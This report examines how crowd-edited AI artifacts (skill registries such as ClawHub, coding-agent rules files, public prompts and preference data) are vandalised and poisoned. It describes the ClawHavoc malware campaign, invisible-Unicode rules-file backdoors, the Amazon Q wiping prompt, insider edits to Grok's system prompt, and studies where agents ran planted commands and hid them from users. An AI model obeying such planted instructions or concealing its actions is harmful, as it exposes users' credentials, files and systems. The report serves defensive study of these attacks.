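# Vandalism and Poisoning of Crowd-Edited Prompts, Rules and Feedback That Steer AI

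## What are crowd-edited artifacts, and how do they steer AI systems?

A crowd-edited artifact is a text or dataset that many outsiders can change and that an AI system reads as instructions or learns from. Wikipedia is the best-known text that almost anyone can edit, and its volunteers have dealt with vandals since 2001. AI systems now take some of their direction from material that people write and maintain in a similar way. An edit to this material can change what a system does, sometimes for users who have never heard of the edited page.

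The crowd-edited artifacts in this report fall into three families, of which shared prompt and skill libraries are the newest. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to work from. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. People publish skills in a registry, a public site where others can search for and install skills, prompts or software packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public skills at 1.43 million, nine times as many as three months earlier.

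Community rule sets are the second family. The most common kind is the rules file, a text file that sets out how AI coding agents should behave in a software project. Many projects accept changes from strangers through pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can inspect, discuss, and then merge or refuse. The family also includes principles that members of the public write for a model to follow.

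The remaining kind is crowdsourced feedback. Users rate an answer thumbs up or down, or choose the better of two, and the company stores the results as preference data to train later models. Raters cannot rewrite this dataset the way editors rewrite a wiki page, but anyone who can add records to it can change what models learn from it.

### Reading and learning

A run-time artifact is a file or text that the system reads while it works, such as a prompt, a skill or a rules file. It influences the model through the context window, the span of text a model can take into account at once. Before each reply, the software around the model fills this window, usually starting with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and then adding the user's request, the conversation so far and any files the task needs. The model processes all of this as one sequence and produces the next piece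 of text. In an agent, some of that text is a command that the software carries out.

Developers train models to give an operator's words more weight than those of a stray document, but this learned tendency can fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits that failure by placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. An attacker who edits a skill or a rules file needs less trickery, because the system already loads the file as instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) makes this point about a skill's main file, which the model interprets as trusted context.

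That file, SKILL.md, opens with a short block of metadata (name, description, sometimes permissions), followed by instructions in ordinary prose. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a three-level scheme in which agents load only the level they need into the context window. They typically load the name and description first, the full instructions once a task matches them, and the bundled files when the instructions call for them. Any level can cause harm. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that a misleading description can make an agent choose the skill more often. Hostile instructions can redirect the agent, and a hostile script can do damage directly.

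*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that code bundled with a skill runs with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's own. Android malware has to break into a device and then gain further rights on it, but *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) finds that a malicious skill needs neither step because the user has already granted the access. The same study notes that an attack through a skill can be written entirely in natural language, whereas attacks through browser extensions require programming.

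A training-time artifact is one that developers use to change the model itself. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the first and longest phase, developers adjust the weights so that the model better predicts large amounts of collected text, much of it from public websites. Later, in preference training, people compare answers, and developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more answers like the ones people preferred. Developers often do this with the help of a second model that has learned to predict people's choices.

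The two routes differ in strength and in how long their effects last. A bad line in a skill takes full effect the next time an agent loads the skill. Its influence ends when it leaves the context window, though any damage the agent has already done, such as deleting a file, remains. In a training set, a single bad record is diluted by many others, and experiments have measured how many false ratings it takes to matter. If the record does have an effect, it reaches every user of the model, and nobody can open a file and find the offending sentence. Some texts take both routes. For example, an agent may look up a Wikipedia article during a task, and a developer may collect the same article for training.

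### The path of a bad edit

Vandalism is a deliberately harmful edit, usually made by one person and often easy to see. Poisoning means adding or altering material so that a system that uses it behaves as the attacker wants, and a competent poisoner wants the change to go unnoticed. Coordinated manipulation means several accounts, real or fake, acting together to get a change accepted or to move a score.

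Suppose a shared skill helps agents tidy spreadsheets, and someone adds a sentence telling the agent to send a copy of each file to an outside address. They submit the edit as a pull request, an upload to a registry, or a saved change on a wiki, which takes very little effort. An attacker can also publish a clean skill and alter it in an update after people have installed it, which is one of the routes *Securing the AI Agent* lists.

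The next stage is acceptance, where the site or project has its best chance to stop the edit. It can hold a contribution back until a trusted person approves it, which is called pre-publication review. It can also run an automated scanner, which will wrongly flag some share of harmless contributions, known as its false-alarm rate. A community that decides by vote can require bridging, under which a contribution passes only if people who usually disagree with each other approve it. There may also be no check at this stage. *Agent Skills in the Wild* names two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, that gather skills from third parties without mandatory security review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that registries check scripts, written instructions and the origin of any borrowed components. It also warns that presenting scanned skills as vetted overstates what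 a scan can guarantee.

Once the edit is accepted, the registry serves the new version, other sites copy it, and users' machines fetch it. A cooldown, a fixed wait between a new version's publication and its use, gives others time to notice a problem. Next, a user installs the skill and an agent selects it for a task. A company can still intervene at this stage by keeping an inventory of its skills, reviewing each before installation and watching for later changes, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* advises. The last chance to intervene is when the agent acts. The sentence about copying files may have no effect if the agent lacks permission to contact outside addresses or has to ask a person first.

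*Agent Skill Security* (2026) similarly divides a skill's life into admission to a repository, retrieval by search, selection by the agent, execution and later change. It argues that existing defenses tend to address one stage in isolation. This is a fair criticism, because a check at admission does nothing about an update made a month later unless the update has to pass the check too.

A false rating follows a similar route. A user submits it with a click, and it is accepted if it passes whatever filter the company applies to feedback. It then enters a dataset used to train a new model, and its effect appears when the company releases that model. Users see only the finished product, so almost all the later checks fall to the developer, who can screen the data and test the model before release.

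### Copies that outlive the correction

On May 31, 2018, people who searched Google for the California Republican Party saw "Nazism" listed among the party's ideologies, next to "Conservatism" and "Market liberalism". The list appeared in a knowledge panel, a box of summary facts that Google fills from public sources such as Wikipedia. Engadget's *Google search showed 'Nazism' as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018) reports that Google removed the label after Vice News asked about it, and that the company blamed vandalism its filters had missed. A spokesperson said the panel would have corrected itself once Google had processed the removal from Wikipedia. So Wikipedia's editors had already fixed their page while Google was still showing its own copy of the vandalized text.

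Accounts differ on which edit Google picked up. According to an Associated Press report carried by Gadgets 360, Wikipedia's change log shows that an anonymous user added the term on May 24 and another editor reversed the change a week later. A similar edit on May 31 lasted about a minute. Poynter (2018) attributed the panel to the one-minute edit, which would mean that Google's software happened to visit the page during that minute. Quartz pointed to the earlier edit, which had stood long enough for Google to store it and keep showing it. Quartz's explanation is more likely because it requires no coincidence, but the statements from Google and Wikipedia's parent foundation that Engadget printed do not establish which edit Google used.

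The panel only displayed a false fact, and no AI agent acted on it. Skills spread in much the same way, with weaker links back to the source. Jia and colleagues cite developers' reports that skills circulate as copied snapshots without the original's address or version, so an author who fixes a mistake can't correct the copies. Names don't help much in tracing them, because 58.73% of the skills in the study share a name with another. Skills also call on other skills. Depending on how the team counted, 60% to 78% of the security-relevant skills that a given skill relied on came in only through an intermediate skill, so a reviewer who read just the top file would miss them. In an unrelated repository, the team found copies of a known malicious skill from ClawHub, a registry that attackers have used to distribute such skills.

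Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" page is a harmless example of a crowd-edited page that came to steer AI systems. Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors, maintain it as a guide to phrases and formatting typical of chatbots. According to a notice at the top, the page is advice that the wider community has not reviewed. The guide is meant to be "descriptive, not prescriptive", and it advises editors not to treat the signs as the problem to be fixed, since that could make detection harder. In early 2026 Siqi Chen used the guide to build a skill called *Humanizer*, whose version history records a complete rewrite from the raw Wikipedia text. The skill instructs an agent to scan a draft for the patterns, which volunteers had collected to catch machine-written text, and replace them so that the text is harder to recognize.

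Nobody poisoned this skill, and edits to the Wikipedia page reach it only when someone rewrites the skill by hand. That person could catch a vandal's line, or preserve it in the skill if the page was vandalized at the time. Copies of the skill then diverge. Hermes Agent, another agent program, installs by default a version of Chen's *Humanizer* that lists 34 patterns, while the original has 29 under the same version number, 2.5.1. A different account republished *Humanizer* on ClawHub as version 1.0.0, and a numbered software package also includes a copy that later corrections do not reach. Anyone trying to remove a bad line would have to find each copy separately. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compares skills' metadata, prose and code to detect undeclared copies, which can help an investigator who knows of one bad skill find others related to it.

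Recall is harder still with training-time artifacts. Deleting a false record from the dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The developer has to retrain without the record, or train the model further in the hope of undoing its effect. Even then, users who have downloaded the old weights may keep running them.

### Why a machine may follow what a reader would doubt

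A person who sees "Nazism" listed beside "Fiscal conservatism" will probably suspect a prank, because readers have expectations about the subject. They can also check the page's history or ignore what looks wrong. The software behind the 2018 panel had filters for vandalism, but when these missed the edit, it had no other way to detect that the entry was absurd.

Today's language models have far more background knowledge, and an agent will sometimes refuse or report a suspicious instruction. But an agent that loads a skill is supposed to follow its instructions, including odd-looking steps that the skill's author had good reason to write. An instruction to send a file to an outside address could be sabotage or part of an ordinary backup routine, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

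People also see less of the material than machines do. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said the 2018 edit "was not visible to Wikipedia readers" in the text of the article, which may help explain why it lasted a week. Few users read a skill in full before they install it, and fewer reread it after an update. Casual readers catch a good deal of vandalism on busy wiki pages, but an instruction file opened mostly by machines has few such readers to catch it.

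### Four attackers

How well a defense works depends on who is attacking. The four attackers below differ in how many accounts they control, how much time they have and how much others trust them.

| Attacker | Accounts | Time | Trust | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone vandal | One, or none where a site allows anonymous edits | Minutes | None | Amusement, attention or a grudge |
| Group of fake accounts | Many, under one person or group | Days to months | Little for each account, but an appearance of wide support | Moving a score, winning a vote, making a bad contribution look popular |
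| Patient insider | One or a few, with a real record of work | Months or years | High | Getting a harmful change past reviewers, or gaining the power to approve it |
| Hijacked trusted account | One, stolen from its owner | Hours or days, until someone notices | High, but it belongs to the owner | Sending a harmful update to people who already rely on the account |

The anonymous editor of 2018 fits the description of a lone vandal. Security researchers call a fake account a Sybil when it is one of many that a single person or group controls. Sybils are most useful in large numbers, so they threaten ratings, votes and download counts more than they threaten careful line-by-line review. Patient insiders can work together, and if enough of them become moderators, they can capture the community, meaning that they protect their own edits from everyone else. A hijacker doesn't need this preparation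 because the account's owner has already built a reputation, but the hijacker has to use it before the owner gets the account back.

A site that accepts edits only from accounts older than a month will turn away most lone vandals, but an operator of fake accounts can create them early and wait. The rule does not slow the insider or the hijacker, since both use accounts that passed the age limit long ago.

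## How have shared prompt and skill libraries been poisoned?

ClawHub, the registry involved in most of the known cases, serves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

Unlike a wiki, ClawHub lets publishers edit only their own skills. An attacker without a stolen account therefore has to publish a new skill and get people or agents to pick it.

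### From upload to use

A publisher uploads a folder, and ClawHub stores it as a numbered version under the publisher's name. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a version never changes after publication, so any change requires a new version. The public page shows the files, a summary, the change history, download and star counts, and security scan results.

To rank search results, ClawHub compares the query with each skill's text by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The registry's technical documentation, OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, adds that a skill gains a bonus when its name matches words in the query, and a smaller one for popularity. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, write the score as a sum:

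score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm in this formula, a skill's first 579 downloads raise its score by more than the next 19,000 do.

Agents use the same search to find skills. *Hijacking trust*, a March 2026 report from the security company Silverfort, describes how an OpenClaw agent searches for a skill, then chooses from the results by name, summary and score. Once installed, the skill shares the agent's permissions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that these permissions cover the files where other programs keep passwords and access keys, and that the user never approves access to each one separately.

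### The ClawHavoc campaign

A timeline by Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads, at least 14 of them, to January 27–29, 2026. By February 1 the total had passed 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. The skills offered things that OpenClaw's early users wanted, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summaries and tools for betting on Polymarket. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

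Koi (2026), a security company, found that the skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, where the attackers claimed that the skill would not work until the user installed another program. Windows users had to download and open an archive whose password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting it. The program inside recorded keystrokes. Mac users had to visit a web page, copy a command and paste it into the Terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

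The skill folder needed to contain only directions to the malware, not the malware itself. A cautious person might hesitate to paste an unknown command into a terminal. But software often needs other software, so the instruction could seem routine, and an agent with terminal access could run the command itself.

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw bot go through all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, then checked its findings. They found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry. Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The other six worked differently: two hid a back door in working code, where it opened during an ordinary search, and one was presented as a weather tool but sent away the file in which OpenClaw stores its settings and keys. Koi did not report how many people had followed the fake setup steps, so the damage is unknown.

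OpenClaw's creator responded on February 2–3 with a button for reporting skills. More than three separate reports hid a skill automatically, so users could act without waiting for a moderator. But someone with four accounts could also hide an honest competitor's skill, at least until a moderator restored it.

OpenClaw then announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, under which each new skill was scanned after publication. The registry blocked downloads of skills rated "malicious" but only added a warning to those rated "suspicious". By November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, the registry was instead keeping new releases out of search and installation until they passed the checks. The age rule also became stricter, and a user's guide on ClawHub gives the minimum as 14 days.

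An extra week is a small obstacle to an attacker who needs few accounts. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* traces the packages to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. A limit on uploads per account would have hindered this campaign more than the age rule did, though the attacker could have registered more accounts.

### Why the totals differ

Koi's total rose to 824 by February 16. By then ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to just under 8%. Researchers had reached the figure of 1,184 by February 5, so it can't be a later stage of Koi's count. It covers packages linked to known accounts, which can include repeat uploads and entries moderators have already removed. A snapshot of the live registry would miss both.

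A third team, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, scanned a copy of ClawHub from the same week and confirmed far fewer malicious skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 among 3,984, a set that also included the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh. The team merged different versions of the same skill, counted only cases that a person had confirmed, and say their count is too low. These choices probably do not explain the whole gap between 76 and 341. The paper also reports that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue, a figure that is easy to mistake for the malicious share but is about seven times as large.

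| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1–2 | 341 of 2,857 | Every skill then on ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | 76 of 3,984 | Cases confirmed by hand, with versions merged |
| VPN Central | February 5 | 1,184 | Packages linked to 12 accounts |
| Koi | February 16 | 824 of more than 10,700 | ClawHub after further growth |

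*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure from the technology company Cisco, which put ClawHavoc at over 800 skills and "roughly 20%" of the registry. Koi's numbers do not support that share.

The number of attackers may matter more than the number of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. One person with a template can produce hundreds of entries in a few days, so a jump in the total may just mean that one operation has sped up.

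### What 157 confirmed cases did

*Do Not Mention This to the User*, first released as *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, is the most careful large study. Its researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries other than ClawHub, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.

The researchers first used software to search for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model to read the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it sent these anywhere or contacted an undisclosed address. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills whose behavior needed review. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably so, and confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

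Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code, typically to collect passwords and access keys. Another 16 overrode the agent's instructions. One email skill, for instance, contained instructions to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and not to mention it to the user. A single publisher released 85 of the 157. Each of these imitated a different brand and included the same 26 lines of text assuring users that their credentials were safe.

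In one case, much like a malicious wiki edit, somebody copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines. These instructed the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the change immediately, but someone with only the copy would have had to notice three ordinary-looking lines among hundreds.

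The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and a malicious skill can wait longer or act only under certain conditions. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that had never fired during the test. Some of these candidates may be harmless, but the true total could be well above 157. The sites removed all the skills that the researchers reported.

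A share of 0.16% is far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub. The lower figure comes from a study with a stricter standard of proof, and its collection predates most of the ClawHavoc uploads and does not draw on ClawHub. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills from skillsmp.com in February and found 83 built to steal credentials, about 0.5%. They also traced one malicious program to 330 files in 70 code repositories, under 15 skill names.

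### After the scanners arrived

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May 2026, when scanning was already in place. It found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two of them, uploaded on May 17, offered help with the trading site TradingView and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and a different program. One of the two had a "Pass" from the automated audit, more than three months after Koi had publicly described the trick.

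A third skill, omnicogg, carried an installer for Atomic Stealer in a file padded to 22 megabytes, a size that many scanners skip. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that the skill was downloaded over 5,000 times in less than three weeks, though a download does not prove that anyone ran it.

The other two skills installed no malware. One, money-radar, was advertised as an adviser on banks, brokers and money transfers. Before answering any question about finance, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without releasing a new version, so even a thorough review of the skill could not have shown what users would later be told.

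The last one, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell once the apparent demand attracted outside buyers. Unit 42 describes how these buyers could lose money but gives no figure for actual losses. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

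*MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unknown and came from three sites that already ran security checks. Ou and colleagues recount that in June the European Union's cybersecurity service described a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that again relied on harmful installation steps.

### Getting found and getting chosen

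Uploading a bad skill achieves little if nobody installs it. Saha and colleagues tested how much wording alone could help a skill get installed, using 100 real skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories. They changed only the text of the main file, SKILL.md, and did not upload the altered versions.

In the search experiment, a program built a passage of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), keeping the additions that brought the skill's embedding closer to a query such as "travel". The passage did not have to make sense, and one published example is a string of loosely related travel words. When an OpenAI embedding model ranked the skills, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. When placed among the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time.

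The second result is more impressive because, in a list of about 20, an entry would land in the top three by luck only about one time in seven, but in the top ten roughly half the time. The attack also depended on feedback from the right model. When the program had only the scores of a different embedding model, the altered skills reached the OpenAI top ten in about 50% of cases, no better than luck.

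These rankings ignored popularity, so the team repeated the test with the ClawHub-style formula. When credited with 579 downloads each, the average in a sample of 3,000, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The team then took the 50 newest skills on the site and gave the altered versions no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, once the formula counted early downloads.

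So popularity holds back a new skill only when its rivals already have some. It cannot separate good skills from bad when all of them are a few minutes old, and the logarithm limits an established skill's lead. Neither test shows a skill with no downloads overtaking a long-standing favorite, which would be harder.

Giving downloads more weight in a registry would increase the reward for faking them. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had pushed a test skill's download count above 4,000 because ClawHub did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. ClawHub later limited repeat downloads, but in March Silverfort's researchers found a function that skipped those limits. They published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, and after they added more than 20,000 fake downloads to its count, it rose to first place in its category.

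The skill then ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. Each time, it sent Silverfort the user's account name and the name of their network. The researchers kept it mild on purpose, but it ran on the machines of people who had not agreed to a test. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find an email and calendar skill, it picked theirs and gave the high score as its reason. The flaw let one attacker get the effect of thousands of fake accounts without creating them. OpenClaw fixed it within a day of the report.

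Saha and colleagues separately tested how agents choose between skills. They showed an agent two skills that did the same thing, but added a sentence to one skill's description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to prefer it, or claimed that it was trustworthy or well maintained. Across four models, with 2,000 trials each, agents chose the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Exaggeration and direct commands worked best. The agents could not check the claims from the description, but apparently took them as evidence.

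The paper provides only a limited basis for estimating real risk. It covers one registry, five categories and four models, and its agents chose between two candidates, while an agent in ordinary use may choose among many. It also tested ranking, selection and evasion of scanners separately, so multiplying the percentages would not give the success rate of a complete attack. Silverfort's trial is better evidence that the steps can work together, although it relied on a flaw that no longer exists.

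### A library of plain prompts

Shared prompts can put users at risk even when they contain no scripts. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, runs a public prompt library called Prompt Hub. In June 2025 the security company Noma Security described a flaw in it, which it named AgentSmith. An entry could include settings as well as text, and one setting could route the user's traffic to the model provider through a proxy server controlled by the entry's publisher. Anyone who tried such an entry would send their prompts, uploaded files and OpenAI access key through that server, where the publisher could copy them or change the model's answers on the way back.

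Noma demonstrated the attack and did not report any theft from real users. It had told LangChain in late October 2024, and the company deployed a fix about a week later, with a warning for people who copy an entry that contains a custom proxy. The wording of the prompt could be innocent, so a reviewer who read only the text would have approved it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found the same method in a published skill, which sent every request meant for Anthropic's Claude models through an outside server and replaced the models with another one.

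## What can a tampered rules file make an AI agent do?

An attacker who tampers with a rules file can get a coding agent to do almost anything it has permission to do on a developer's machine. The agent may run commands, search for passwords, or add a security flaw to software that other people will use. The rules file is already in the project folder and the agent loads it when work begins there, so nobody has to find and install it as they would a skill.

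### How rules files reach the agent

Each product looks for particular file names. Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, reads the files in the .cursor/rules folder, or a single .cursorrules file in older projects. GitHub Copilot looks for copilot-instructions.md in the project's .github folder, and Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Agents from several companies read a common format, AGENTS.md, so one file can direct all of them.

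The software loads these files at the start of a session or only when the agent works on a certain part of the project, depending on the product and its settings. It places their text in the context window near the system prompt or the user's request, as guidance for the agent to follow. Most of the text covers routine matters, such as how to name files, which libraries to use, and how to run the tests.

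A tampered rules file can make an agent follow harmful instructions even when the developer's request doesn't mention the file. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 20 harmful instructions into a rules file, one at a time, and tested each with five different requests on Cursor. When the request pointed to the rules file, the agent obeyed 15 of the 20. With the other four requests, one of which was to rewrite the project's README, it obeyed 18 or 19.

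Developers often copy rules from strangers. When Liu and colleagues drew on awesome-cursorrules, a collection of rules files on GitHub, it had more than 33,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and 2,800 forks (copies under other people's accounts). Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, lists posts on developer forums, pull requests to popular projects, and starter templates as other ways to spread them. A poisoned file often survives when someone forks the project.

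### Instructions that reviewers could not see

Karliner works for Pillar Security, which in March 2025 described an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. The attack hides a message in a rules file using invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes several of these, some of which control the direction of text or join letters together. A person looking at the file can't see them, but a language model receives them with the rest of the text and can read a message encoded in them.

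Pillar hid such a message in a harmless-looking rules file about web pages, then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The script would have run for anyone who opened the page. The hidden message described the line as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it, and the agent left it out of its reply to the developer. Pillar showed that the same attack also worked in GitHub Copilot.

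A company that sells AI security ran these demonstrations and did not report a success rate. The demonstrations show that the attack was possible in both products and that a careful reviewer could have missed it. The hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests.

Pillar told Cursor about the problem on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied on March 6 that users were responsible for the risk, and maintained this after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on March 12, the day it heard from Pillar, that users are responsible for reviewing the code Copilot suggests. This answer is reasonable up to a point, since the extra line was visible in the generated page, but it leaves the developer to catch the result of an instruction that the maintainer had no way to see.

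On May 1, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps maintainers who review pull requests there, but it doesn't flag harmful instructions written in visible text. Liu and colleagues used only visible text in their tests.

### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction in the code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that people install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is in a public repository, and the instruction reached users through Amazon's own release process. As with a tampered rules file, the harmful text came from a source that users had already decided to trust.

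The attacker first obtained an access token, a credential that lets a program act on GitHub. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token was in the configuration of the system that builds the extension and had broader permissions than it should have. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports, based on the public change log, that someone using the name lkmanka58 added the harmful text to the repository on July 13.

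404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the planted prompt, which told an agent to clean the computer "to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The prompt also named commands for shutting down cloud servers and deleting stored data and user accounts. Amazon's release process automatically included the change. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the release, version 1.84.0, to July 17.

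According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the token let the attacker commit code to the repository without having to persuade a reviewer. Of the four attackers, this one most resembles the hijacker of a trusted account, except that the account belonged to an automated build system. Tom's Hardware instead described the attack as a simple pull request, which makes it sound as if a careless reviewer had approved it.

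AWS found that the malicious code went out with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error the attacker had made, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. None of Amazon's checks had stopped the release. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". Johnivan mentions speculation that a working version might have put a million developers at risk, but no one has reported any damage.

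Accounts of the discovery differ. Daily Security Review dates it to July 23, after outside researchers raised the alarm. Tom's Hardware found that Amazon had apparently removed the prompt from the source code on July 18 and changed its contribution guidelines the same day. If so, the company removed the prompt five days before it publicly warned people who had the bad version installed.

Amazon revoked and replaced the credentials, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It also told users to update any copies or derivatives of the extension.

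Amazon has since had to fix weaknesses that involve files in a user's own project. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that instructions in a malicious file could lead its coding tools to run commands without asking the user, and that invisible characters could hide those instructions. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a simpler problem that an attacker could exploit without manipulating a model. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

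### Changes from inside xAI

People inside a company can also tamper with an agent's instructions. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok asked it to show its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed it.

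On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed the prompt without authorization. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

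The attacker in the Amazon case had to obtain a credential first, while xAI's insiders already had access. People noticed the February change to Grok's prompt by reading the prompt, which xAI had not tried to keep secret and which anyone could get Grok to display. They noticed the May change because Grok gave strange answers.

Letting outsiders read a prompt but not edit it gives a company extra reviewers without exposing the prompt to vandals. Readers can compare versions, find the line that caused an odd answer, and contradict a false explanation. But they usually do this after the change has taken effect, and they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

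People also have to read a public file to notice tampering. The Amazon Q repository was public too, and the harmful text went into a release four days after it appeared there. Grok's prompt was short, in plain English, and of interest to many people who wanted to catch the company doing something wrong. Few people choose to read the source code of an editor extension.

### How often agents obeyed in 2025

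Liu and colleagues built a testing program called AIShellJack to measure how often a planted rule works. They took five rules files from awesome-cursorrules and paired each with a real software project. They then wrote 314 harmful instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of methods that intruders use, such as searching for passwords, creating user accounts and turning off security software.

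The researchers removed giveaway words such as "steal" and described each task as debugging the agent had to do first. For each test, the program opened the project with one instruction in its rules file, prompted the agent to reorganize the code, and recorded the agent's commands for up to three minutes.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, the agent carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. In a comparison of products and models on one of the projects, Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot. The lowest rate in that comparison was 41.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot.

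A follow-up article on the same experiments, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), calls the weakness architectural because it appeared in both products and with every model tested. The results support that, but the gap between Cursor and Copilot suggests that the software around a model can prevent many attacks.

These rates depend on how the tests were designed. The researchers let the agents run commands without asking for approval, which they say many developers also do. They ran each test only once. They counted an attack as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the planted task, even if it did not finish, though a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes were complete. In a smaller test of wording, the agent obeyed 15 of 20 instructions with the full framing and none of the same 20 when the text no longer described the task as mandatory.

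Attackers can get around approval prompts. In another test, the planted rule instructed the agent to write the commands into the project's main program file. The file it produced contained the harmful code in 277 of 314 attempts. A developer who later ran the program normally would carry out the attack without seeing a request to approve it.

### Why the model cannot just ignore the instructions

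Many defenses against prompt injection rely on separating instructions from data. For example, an agent summarizing an email should treat any command in the email as text to summarize. Some developers mark outside text with special labels to help agents make this distinction. But a rules file consists entirely of instructions, and an agent that ignored them all would be useless to the developer who wrote the file. The agent therefore has to work out which instructions are bad.

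Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Skill-Inject* using skills, which, like rules files, consist entirely of instructions. They planted harmful lines in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. In 76 of these, no user could want the result. One line, for example, was a ransomware attack worded as a data-security procedure. It had the agent encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server, and delete the originals.

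The other 126 cases depended on context. In one, a skill for making presentations told the agent to upload a backup to a "central server" after every change. Such an instruction can be sabotage or routine, so the researchers ran these cases three ways: with no further information, with a policy in the system prompt that allowed the action, and with a policy that forbade it.

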